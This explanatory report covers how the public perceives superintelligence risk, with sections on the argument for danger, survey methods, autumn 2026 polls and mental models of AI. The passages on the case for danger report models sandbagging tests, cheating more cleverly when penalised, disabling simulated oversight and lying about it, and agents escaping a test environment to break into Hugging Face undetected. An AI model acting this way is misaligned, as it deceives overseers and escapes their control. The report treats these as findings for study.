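# How the public understands the risks of superintelligence, and which AI risks it discounts

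## What the public is being asked to judge

Researchers who study the public understanding of AI risk ask how people without special training think artificial intelligence (AI) could go wrong, how likely they think that is, and what they want companies and governments to do about it. A growing part of this work concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but several companies are trying to. The leaders of two of them, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), have said publicly that the attempt could go badly wrong. Most of the evidence on what ordinary people think about this comes from the United States and dates from 2025 and 2026, so findings about "the public" usually describe American adults.

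### The basic terms

The idea of superintelligence is older than the companies pursuing it. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Present-day definitions vary in strictness, and people who answer a survey see only the wording the pollster chose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence under current conditions, defines it in its petition as outperforming all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) wrote "most cognitive tasks", which is easier to meet because a system could beat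 everyone at most tasks and still be very bad at a few.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. In the second case, people survive but never again decide what happens to them. Survey questions sometimes combine the two. For example, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked an audience about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", wording they took from an earlier survey of AI researchers.

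Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. An ordinary malfunction, such as a chatbot inventing a legal case, does not qualify, because someone can notice the error and fix it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It also distinguishes an active form, in which systems undermine oversight, from a passive one, in which people hand over so many decisions that their control weakens.

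Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, for example to break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon. The system may work exactly as its user wishes. Misuse can overlap with loss of control, since a person could instruct an AI system to escape oversight. Many harms, such as job losses, fit neither category.

### The argument for danger, and where people doubt it

The case that superintelligence could be dangerous has four steps:

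1. AI systems may come to surpass humans at nearly every intellectual task.
2. Developers find it hard to give such systems the right goals, and hard to check which goals a system has ended up with.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals could resist attempts to correct it or switch it off.
4. Developers are under pressure to hurry, so they may go ahead before anyone has solved these problems.

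Many researchers find it more plausible that machines may surpass people now that AI helps to build AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of systems does more of the work of designing the next. The main doubt is how soon this will lead to anything near superintelligence. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News in September 2026 that current systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected a comprehensive match to take years, if not decades. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, thought it plausible that progress would slow or level off by 2030 for lack of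 data or energy, but also plausible that it would continue or accelerate dramatically. A long delay would give people more time to prepare but would not refute the rest of the argument.

The difficulty with goals comes from how developers make these systems. They adjust the strengths of a vast number of connections in a network until its outputs score well in training, rather than writing a goal into the program, so the network may learn to pursue something they did not intend. This can happen because the score is a poor measure of what developers want. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. A system can also learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they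 moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend.

Models are also hard to check because they increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models did worse on ability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Paul Christiano, who co-invented one of the standard training methods and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly (Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

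Some people suggest, however, that today's chatbots may be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting human goals and values. Kestin put this point to Soares, a prominent advocate of the view that superintelligence is dangerous, at the event where they ran their survey. The doubt is reasonable, but it only partly answers the concern, because a system can accurately understand what people want and still act on something else.

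An AI system could resist correction without malice or a survival instinct. It will usually achieve less of its goal if someone shuts it down or retrains it, so avoiding both can become a means to that goal. Laboratory studies have found partial examples of this behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. They also stress that models in such experiments typically fail in basic ways or that researchers detect them. Sceptics build on this, arguing that AI systems will never acquire the abilities they would need, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

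An incident in July 2026 gave some reason to be less confident in monitoring. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) were taking a hacking test in an environment that OpenAI had meant to be isolated. They found a way onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they obtained material that helped them score higher, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. OpenAI has said that the agents coordinated through message boards without anyone detecting it. People did regain control, however. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, but even he says that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully.

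Amodei describes the commercial pressure to hurry as a "race to the bottom", and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* complains that a pause in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost". The main doubt is whether competition has to work against safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which job candidates tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then become much more interested in it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei has an obvious interest in presenting his own company this way, and he concedes that the race to the bottom is "very real".

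Because the steps form a chain, modest disagreements about each can add up to a large disagreement about the whole. Someone who gives every step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, puts the whole chain at about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Someone who gives every step 50% arrives at about 6%. These figures are illustrative, and they give the chance that all four conditions hold, not the chance of a catastrophe. Real estimates also depend on what people do in the meantime. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and he hopes for better than that. Amodei objects to talk of "grim cosmic dice" because he thinks the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them, and that the right choices could make it very small.

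Superintelligence would still pose dangers if the problem of control were solved. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned in September 2026 that companies which managed to control superintelligence would have created the most intense concentration of power in history.

### Who counts as a layperson, and why their views matter

In this report, a layperson is anyone without special training in how AI systems work, how to make them safe or how to regulate them. People who use chatbots every day or are experts in another field, such as surgeons and physicists, are still laypeople if they lack this training.

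Public opinion is poor evidence on whether a superintelligent system would resist correction, because a majority can be wrong about that. But AI policy also involves questions that no technical finding can answer, such as how much danger is acceptable in exchange for new medicines, and who should get to decide. People building the technology agree that the public should help answer these questions. Amodei wrote that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and OpenAI wrote that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "society must answer". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting the ban it calls for.

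The choice is already a practical one in the United States. Six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor of model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Some members of Congress want stronger measures. Three bills would each set up a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Elected officials weighing these options have reason to care what voters will support.

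### How to read a survey

Pollsters cannot question everyone, so they question a sample. A sample is representative if it resembles the population in age, sex, education, region and other characteristics. Pollsters achieve this by choosing people at random, filling quotas, or giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups.

Even a good sample differs from the population by chance, and the margin of error estimates how large that difference is likely to be. For a share *p* among *n* people chosen at random, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). By convention, 1.96 is used so that if a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 results in 100 would fall within that margin of the true figure. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, had 1,277 respondents. With *p* at 50%, where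 the margin is widest, the formula gives 2.7 percentage points, and the pollsters reported 3.

The margin of error is larger for subgroups, reaching almost 6 points for 300 people. It is also larger when comparing two polls. With 1,277 respondents in each, a change of less than about 4 points could be due to chance. The formula accounts only for chance, not for bias from a leading question or from a sample that leaves out people who would have answered differently.

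That last problem is worst in a self-selected sample, where people decide for themselves whether to take part. In the Kestin and Soares survey, about 180 people attended a lecture at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of these, 129 answered questions beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 people. The matched answers can show how those 89 people's views changed over the evening, but not what Americans, or even people at Harvard, think, because anyone indifferent to the subject had stayed at home. A larger self-selected sample has the same problem. The Future of Life Institute once counted almost 65,000 signatures on its statement, about fifty times the Reuters/Ipsos sample, but that count doesn't measure the share of the public that agrees.

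### From ChatGPT to the calls for a slowdown

The main public events since 2022, whose effect on opinion is a separate matter, run as follows.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought conversation with an AI system to a mass audience.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a temporary pause in the largest AI experiments. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause had made little sense at that time, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones.
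- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a single sentence, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.
- 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Steve Bannon among the supporters as well.
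- Summer 2026: OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed similar but less severe incidents involving its own models.
- 6 September 2026: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, urged "extreme caution" and said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", in words that Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reproduced. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.
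- Mid-September 2026: Amodei called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI developers depend on, said a slowdown would not happen.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei disclosed the delay to Anthropic's next model and set out principles for legislation, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported. Within hours OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

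## Concern, perceived likelihood and priority: what surveys measure

A poll on AI risk usually reaches the public as a single percentage, and these percentages can differ widely even when pollsters question similar people at about the same time. In September and October 2026, headline figures for the share of Americans who saw AI as a danger to humanity's survival ranged from 33% to 73%. Some pollsters had asked how worried people were, and others how great they thought the risk was. Questions that compare AI with other political issues produce much lower figures still.

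### The three quantities

Concern is how worried someone says they are. A typical question, from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), is "How concerned are you that artificial intelligence may make your job obsolete", with answers running from very concerned to not concerned at all. "Very concerned" is more than "somewhat concerned", but the answers don't show how much more, and two people who choose the same answer may differ a lot in how worried they are.

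Perceived likelihood is how probable someone thinks an outcome is. In principle this is a number between 0 and 1, and it has a clear meaning only if the question names the outcome and a date. Most polls on AI give no date and offer phrases such as "somewhat likely" or "moderate risk" instead of numbers. Respondents have to decide what these phrases mean. Two people who both think there is a 10% chance of extinction may answer differently, one calling the risk high because so much is at stake and the other calling it low because extinction probably won't happen.

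Priority, which researchers also call salience, is how high an issue ranks for a person relative to other issues. AI can therefore fall in someone's ranking when a war starts or food prices rise, even if that person's view of AI stays the same.

Someone can reasonably score high on one of these measures and low on another. Concern normally reflects both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. A simple way to combine the two is to multiply the probability by the size of the loss, which gives the expected loss. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion lives is an expected loss of 80 million lives, so someone who believes in that chance can sensibly say that extinction is unlikely and that they are very concerned about it. Someone can also think extinction is likely but not worry about it, for instance because they expect it to be centuries away.

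Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not rank it among their top issues, according to a poll that the magazine The Argument ran among 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The share who did the first but not the second was 25%. By subtraction, about 2% did both, 4% did only the second, and 69% did neither.

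| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not call it likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Among voters who called extinction likely, about 7% (2 out of 27) ranked AI among their top two issues, compared with about 5% (4 out of 73) of everyone else. Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anything from about 4% to 11%, so the two groups may not differ. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had almost no bearing on whether a voter treated AI as a leading issue.

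The headline's "don't care" goes too far, though. A voter who ranked AI third counts the same as one who never thinks about it. Some voters may also have taken the question about issues to mean problems politicians can address this year. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. That is plausible, but we can't distinguish it from the other explanations using these figures.

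### Three polls from autumn 2026

The range from 33% to 73% comes from three polls. The highest figure is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,202 people, according to Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. The polling firm Public First conducted the second poll for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported its results. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos conducted the third, which ABC described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

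| Poll | Sample and date | What respondents judged (paraphrased) | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults, published 30 September | How concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Politico | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | How great the risk is that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
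| ABC, Post and Ipsos | 2,545 adults, 9–13 October | How great the risk is of human extinction due to the growth of AI | High 33% |

Quinnipiac measured concern, while the other two polls measured perceived likelihood. The polls also asked about different outcomes. A person can believe that AI might "potentially threaten" human survival, as nuclear weapons do, and still expect humanity to survive. "Destroy humanity" is stronger, although some people may take it to include a collapse that leaves survivors. "Human extinction" is the least ambiguous.

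The headline figures differ mainly because they combine different numbers of answers. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the top two of four answers. Politico's "about two-thirds" combines the top three, whose published shares add up to 63%. The 33% covers only people who called the risk high. Counting only the strong answers in each poll gives 38% (very concerned), 37% (almost certain or significant) and 33% (high), which reduces the gap between highest and lowest from 40 points to 5. The first two polls are also close at the other end of the scale, where 25% told Quinnipiac they were not so concerned or not concerned at all, and 22% told Politico's pollsters the risk was very small or zero.

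Chance alone would probably not produce the remaining 4-point gap between 37% and 33%. The reported margins of error are 2.2 points for the Politico poll and 2 points for the ABC poll. Because the polls are independent, the margin for the difference between them is √(2.2² + 2²), or about 3 points. (Ipsos put some questions to only half the sample. If this was one of them, the margin rises to about 3.6 points.) One possible reason for the gap is that the ABC poll also asked about the risk of AI hacking into secure computers, which 73% of respondents called high. AI systems had already done this that summer, so extinction may have looked remote by comparison.

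"Very concerned", "significant" and "high" are not the same answer, so the match between them could be partly luck. The Czech iDNES.cz report *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* describes people who rated the risk of job losses as "high or very high", so the ABC figures may also combine two answers. A proper test would split one sample at random and give each part a different wording. Still, counting comparable answers removes about 35 points of the 40-point gap, so the three headlines are poor evidence that Americans contradicted themselves or changed their minds within a month.

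Other polls suggest that the wording of the outcome also matters a great deal. YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. Because AI is a technology, this question should have drawn at least as much concern as Quinnipiac's question about AI, but it drew 32 points less. The most likely explanation is that YouGov asked about something that "will cause the end" of humanity, while Quinnipiac asked about something that "could potentially threaten" it, although the polls also differ in date and method.

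General unease probably accounts for some of the 73% who were concerned about survival in September, but it can't account for all of it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, only 7 points more. That is some reason to think people express concern about whatever danger a pollster names. But the YouGov respondents, using the same kind of scale in the same survey, were far more concerned about technology's effect on misinformation (84%) than about the end of the human race (41%). People who expressed concern about everything would have given similar answers to both.

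Poll results on likelihood vary just as widely. In an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, reported by Android Central, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". That is almost twice the 27% who called extinction likely in The Argument's poll of registered voters seven months later. Registered voters may differ from adults in general, and the answer "somewhat likely" lets people agree mildly. Some may also have understood "destroy humanity" as ruining what is good about people rather than killing them.

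The answer options also affect responses to policy questions. Politico's pollsters asked respondents to choose between pausing AI development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it for its benefits. The pause was chosen by 48%, and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, including one to slow down. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who prefer a pause to continuing apparently prefer a slowdown to either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

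### Where AI ranks among other problems

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand action on AI risks, ran one of the larger surveys of how much priority people give AI. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland), and each sample was meant to be nationally representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), two of whose four authors work for the foundation, reports that respondents ranked AI as less important than several other problems, including unemployment, war, mental health and climate change. The result is somewhat easier to believe because it is not obviously convenient for a group that wants AI to be a major issue.

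Many people were concerned about AI even though it ranked low as a priority. Trippenbach and colleagues put the share concerned about losing control of AI at around 60%, both in the Seismic survey and in a British government survey from 2023. Only 31% of the Seismic respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Wide concern and low priority therefore coexist outside the United States too, at least in these four European countries. The figures are combined, so they can't be used to compare, say, Poles with Britons, and they don't cover China, India or any African country.

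Chapman University's fear survey of spring 2026 seems to contradict the finding on priority, because two of Americans' top ten fears were about AI. AI may have become much more important to people in the roughly nine months between the surveys, or the surveys may have measured different things. Chapman's researchers ask people how afraid they are of each item on a long list, then order the items by the share who are afraid. Respondents can say they are afraid of every item, but in a ranking of problems, AI can only move up if something else moves down.

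Suppose all 100 people in a sample fear both government corruption and AI, and all consider corruption the bigger problem. Both would score 100% in a survey of fears, but if people were asked to name the single most important problem, corruption would score 100% and AI zero. So AI can rank among the top ten fears even if almost nobody considers it a leading issue.

The Argument's poll helps to choose between the explanations because it was conducted in the same country as Chapman's survey, at the end of the same spring. Only 6% of voters had AI among their top two issues. That figure should have been higher if the priority people give AI had risen sharply since June 2025. The contrast is probably due mainly to the difference between the questions, although a modest rise is quite possible. Settling this would require asking comparable samples the same ranking question at both dates.

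Priority may have changed more by the autumn. Less than two weeks before the midterm vote, iDNES.cz reported that AI and data centres had become important topics in many American election campaigns, including close races in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from the Trump administration's approach. Much of this concerned the data centres themselves. In the ABC poll, 72% opposed a new one in their own community. Concern about electricity and land use can make AI a major election issue without making existential risk any more important to voters.

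### Prompted and unprompted answers

All the extinction figures so far come from prompted questions, in which the pollster named the danger. Far fewer people mention it when an open question leaves them to think of it themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, looks for people who bring up AI on their own as a possible cause of human extinction. In its survey of 300 online participants, it counted 24% as aware of the risk, a figure it calls rough. A truly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 5 points. People who sign up for online surveys may also know more about AI than the average person, which would make 24% too high.

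An open question can also understate awareness. People type whatever comes to mind first, often in a hurry. They may leave out AI takeover because they have read about it and find the argument weak, or because they take the risk seriously but think of nuclear war and climate change sooner.

Asking people to pick from a list falls between the two approaches, because it reminds them of the options but makes them choose among them. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adult US citizens could select up to three causes they thought most likely to bring about human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, and 26% chose a pandemic. Someone who thought AI might well destroy humanity could still have left it out because they thought three other causes were more likely.

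At the other extreme, a pollster can put most of the answer in the question. In September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether they believed that "in the next few years AI could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave examples including the development of biological and nuclear weapons and the blackmail of users. Of those asked, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure (*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, 2025). Because of the word "could", even someone who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance ought to say yes. The answers also don't show how many people had ever thought about AI and biological weapons before they read the question.

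Internet searches offer a rough check that doesn't involve a pollster. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through 2025, despite repeated public warnings from well-known scientists. People may have used other search terms, or read the news without searching for more. But the low search volume fits the answers to open questions better than the answers to prompted ones.

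Unprompted answers better predict what voters will raise with a politician on their own, while prompted answers better predict how they would react if a campaign or ballot measure put the issue in front of them. The share of voters who write to a politician about human survival will therefore be smaller than the 73% who say they are concerned about it when asked.

### Polls that campaigners pay for

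Several of the organisations behind these polls want stricter rules on AI. They can influence the results by choosing the questions, their wording and their order, and by deciding which results to publish.

The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Significant harm to humanity covers much more than extinction. More importantly, the question is conditional, so it does not measure how likely people think it is that companies will develop AI without proper safeguards.

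The overall probability of harm depends on both cases:

P(harm) = P(harm with safeguards) × P(safeguards) + P(harm without safeguards) × P(no safeguards)

Suppose someone thinks harm is 80% likely without proper safeguards and 10% likely with them, and sees a 70% chance that companies will adopt them. The overall probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.31. This person could honestly answer "very likely" to the institute's question and "unlikely" to a question about whether AI will harm humanity. The institute's wording suits an organisation that campaigns for safeguards, but the question is fair as long as anyone who repeats the result includes the condition about safeguards.

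The institute also tested what people know about AI. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans, and even fewer correctly judged its ability to act to avoid being shut down. People with high scores were more likely to see the risks as good reasons not to develop expert-level or superhuman AI. Knowledge may make people more cautious, but distrust could also raise scores on these questions, because people who already distrust AI are more likely to credit it with alarming abilities.

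*Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey conducted without a campaigner's involvement, also found substantial worry. In it, 40.3% of Americans saw generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) as very or extremely risky for society, while about half as many, 21.7%, saw it as very or extremely beneficial for society. The 10-point gap between this 40% and the sponsored survey's 50% doesn't measure the sponsor's effect, because the Wisconsin question concerned today's tools and the other concerned future systems without safeguards. The results also depend on whether the question is about society or the respondent, since only 23% in the Wisconsin survey saw generative AI as very or extremely risky for themselves.

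Campaigners' polls on regulation produce results much like other pollsters'. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter oversight, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. The institute also examined whether these preferences held when the wording changed, as a sponsor should. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The matching percentages are a coincidence because the questions differ, but it is hard to argue that campaigners manufactured the preference when a university poll found similar support. Selective publication is a harder problem, because a group can withhold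 a disappointing result and comparing published polls will not reveal it.

News organisations have their own reasons to make a result sound dramatic. According to Landymore's headline about the Politico poll, most Americans are "terrified" of AI, but the figures he cites measure how great people think the risk is, and a quarter of the sample called it only moderate. Of the three autumn polls, Quinnipiac's came closest to measuring fear, and 38% of its respondents said they were very concerned.

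## How people picture AI and the ways it could go wrong

Two people who say they are very concerned about AI may be imagining different events. One may be thinking of criminals with better tools, and the other of a machine that decides to get rid of us. Each has a mental model of AI, which is a picture of how it works that they use to predict what it will do. Even a crude model can guide behaviour. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine will blame a wrong answer on a bad website, while someone who thinks of it as a clever friend may blame it on a lapse of memory.

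### How researchers find out what people picture

Prompted questions are a poor way to study how people picture AI, because a pollster who asks whether AI might "turn against" humans has already suggested that AI takes sides. Researchers therefore interview people, ask them to think aloud while using a chatbot, or collect the metaphors and definitions people use. They also run experiments in which participants read a description of an AI system and then say what else they believe about it.

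Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, who study how to communicate risks, developed a more systematic approach. They begin with an expert account of how a danger arises and what can prevent it. They then interview laypeople, using questions that give away as little as possible, and compare the answers with the expert account. The comparison shows what people leave out, what they get wrong, and what they know that the experts missed. Finally, they survey a larger sample to estimate how common each belief is.

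This method works less well for superintelligence than for an established hazard, because experts disagree about much of the account. It is fair to call a lay belief mistaken only where experts largely agree, for example on how a chatbot produces text. No published study seems to apply all these steps to superintelligence, so the evidence comes from separate studies that each cover a part.

### Metaphors and definitions

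*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected metaphors for AI from 12,933 Americans, about 1,000 in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants were recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They completed the sentence "AI is like … because …" after the researchers explained that they wanted to know how people think and were not testing their knowledge. Removing unusable answers, including 276 that looked too much like ChatGPT's, left 11,790 metaphors.

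To sort the metaphors, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into a list of 768 numbers, so that metaphors with similar meanings had similar lists. A clustering program then sorted about 80% of the metaphors into 50 groups. The researchers merged these by hand into 20 groups and added leftover metaphors that closely matched a group's average, bringing the share in a group to about 90%.

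The most common pictures were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). This order depends partly on how the researchers merged answers. If they had combined "search engine" with "library", that group would have been the largest, at 14%. But no picture dominates, however the answers are grouped. About 32% of participants described a device or a store of information (a tool, search engine, computer or library).

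The share of human-like pictures of AI rose by 34% during the study. Comparisons with teachers and friends increased, and comparisons with computers and search engines declined. To measure how human-like a metaphor was, the researchers had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit it better than "it". "Teacher" counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher".

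Cheng and colleagues also report that metaphors became 41% warmer, but that measure is less convincing. The program compared each metaphor with lists of words that people associate with warmth and coldness, and it rated both "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm. Errors like these may average out over thousands of answers, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

The metaphors people use for AI help a little to predict how much they trust it. Participants' age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI tools, along with the date of the survey, accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised it to 21%. People who pictured AI as a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and people who pictured it as a thief trusted it less. The study can't show that these pictures affect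 trust, because someone who already resents AI is more likely to think of a thief.

Definitions show a similar variety. Moreira, Bogucka and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, asked 330 Americans how they would describe AI to a friend. The researchers chose participants to match the population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, and used an algorithm to sort the answers into four groups:

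- a system that analyses information and makes predictions (40%)
- a human-like companion (25%)
- a disruptive force that changes jobs and social norms (23%)
- an assistant that saves time (12%)

The image of AI as a disruptive force mainly describes what AI does to society. Cheng and colleagues asked participants for a metaphor for "how AI works", which may be why only 5% described something that would shape the future.

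### What people think happens inside a chatbot

A chatbot repeatedly predicts the most likely next word, using patterns it learned in training, rather than searching a database, according to the University of Central Florida's guide *How do generative AI tools like ChatGPT work*. Many people picture it differently. When the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked what happens when someone puts a question to a tool like ChatGPT, 45% thought the tool looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. At most 34% gave any other answer, including the right one and "don't know".

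Some of the 45% may have been partly right. Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, and someone who has watched one do so could reasonably call that looking something up. But the chatbot still composes its reply from what it finds, rather than retrieving an exact answer from a database. The 21% may be remembering older customer-service bots, some of which followed prewritten scripts.

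Interviews suggest how picturing AI as a database affects people's behaviour. For *Where Information Comes From*, CNTI, a centre that studies news and technology, interviewed people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least once a week. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library". A big concern in both countries was that the information might be out of date, yet most interviewees treated the presence of links as proof that an answer was accurate, and few checked the links every time. Both reactions make sense for someone who pictures a library, where a book may be old but won't have been made up in response to a question. Because a chatbot produces answers by predicting words, it can give a confident-sounding falsehood with a genuine link next to it.

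The same interviewees often spoke of what a chatbot "knows", "understands" or "thinks". CNTI judged that this was sometimes shorthand but sometimes added to misconceptions people already had. So people seem to have several pictures of AI, rather than a single one that researchers can uncover, and to switch between them depending on what they are doing. The interviews can't show how common this is, and the interviewees, who use chatbots every week and follow the news, probably know more about chatbots than most people.

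### What changes when people picture an autonomous or sentient AI

Experiments can show whether people's picture of AI affects how dangerous they think it is. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 2,702 American adults, designed to separate autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel.

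Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and summarises information. In the autonomous version, Corion can switch itself on at any time and choose its own goals. When a breeze cools the room, it switches itself on and abandons its maths to read about wind and heat. In the version without autonomy, it stays off until someone turns it on. In the sentient version, the breeze gives Corion "intense pleasure", and in the version without sentience, Corion feels nothing. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

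The descriptions had the intended effect. In the first experiment, people who read the autonomous version rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100, compared with 12 for the other version. They also agreed more strongly that AI in general may harm people, but only by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

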